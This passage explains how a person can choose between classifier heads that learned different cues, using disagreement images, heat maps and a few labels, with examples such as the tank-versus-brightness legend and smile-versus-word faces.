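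If the team needs a single classifier, a person must choose the one that uses the intended cue. Sometimes looking at the images is enough to decide. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated the tank legend with bright photographs of tanks and dark photographs of empty forest. An ordinary classifier learned brightness, and their program proposed a second rule. The two images on which the rules disagreed most strongly made it obvious which rule was about tanks. Lee and colleagues used only training images, with heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced each head. When an image joined a digit to a vehicle, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle.

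The person can also label a few examples. Lee and colleagues normally asked for labels on the 16 images where the heads differed most, and found that a single label could be enough. Choosing images at random is less efficient. At a mix rate of 10%, 16 random images have an 18.5% chance of including no conflict example, in which case their labels can't be used to decide which head to keep.

One label is enough only if the right rule is already among the candidates. If a person labels a smiling face marked SAD as "happy", this rules out a head that reads the word. But a head that learned "happy if there is a smile or the word HAPPY" would also label that face "happy". This faulty rule is consistent with three cells of the grid.
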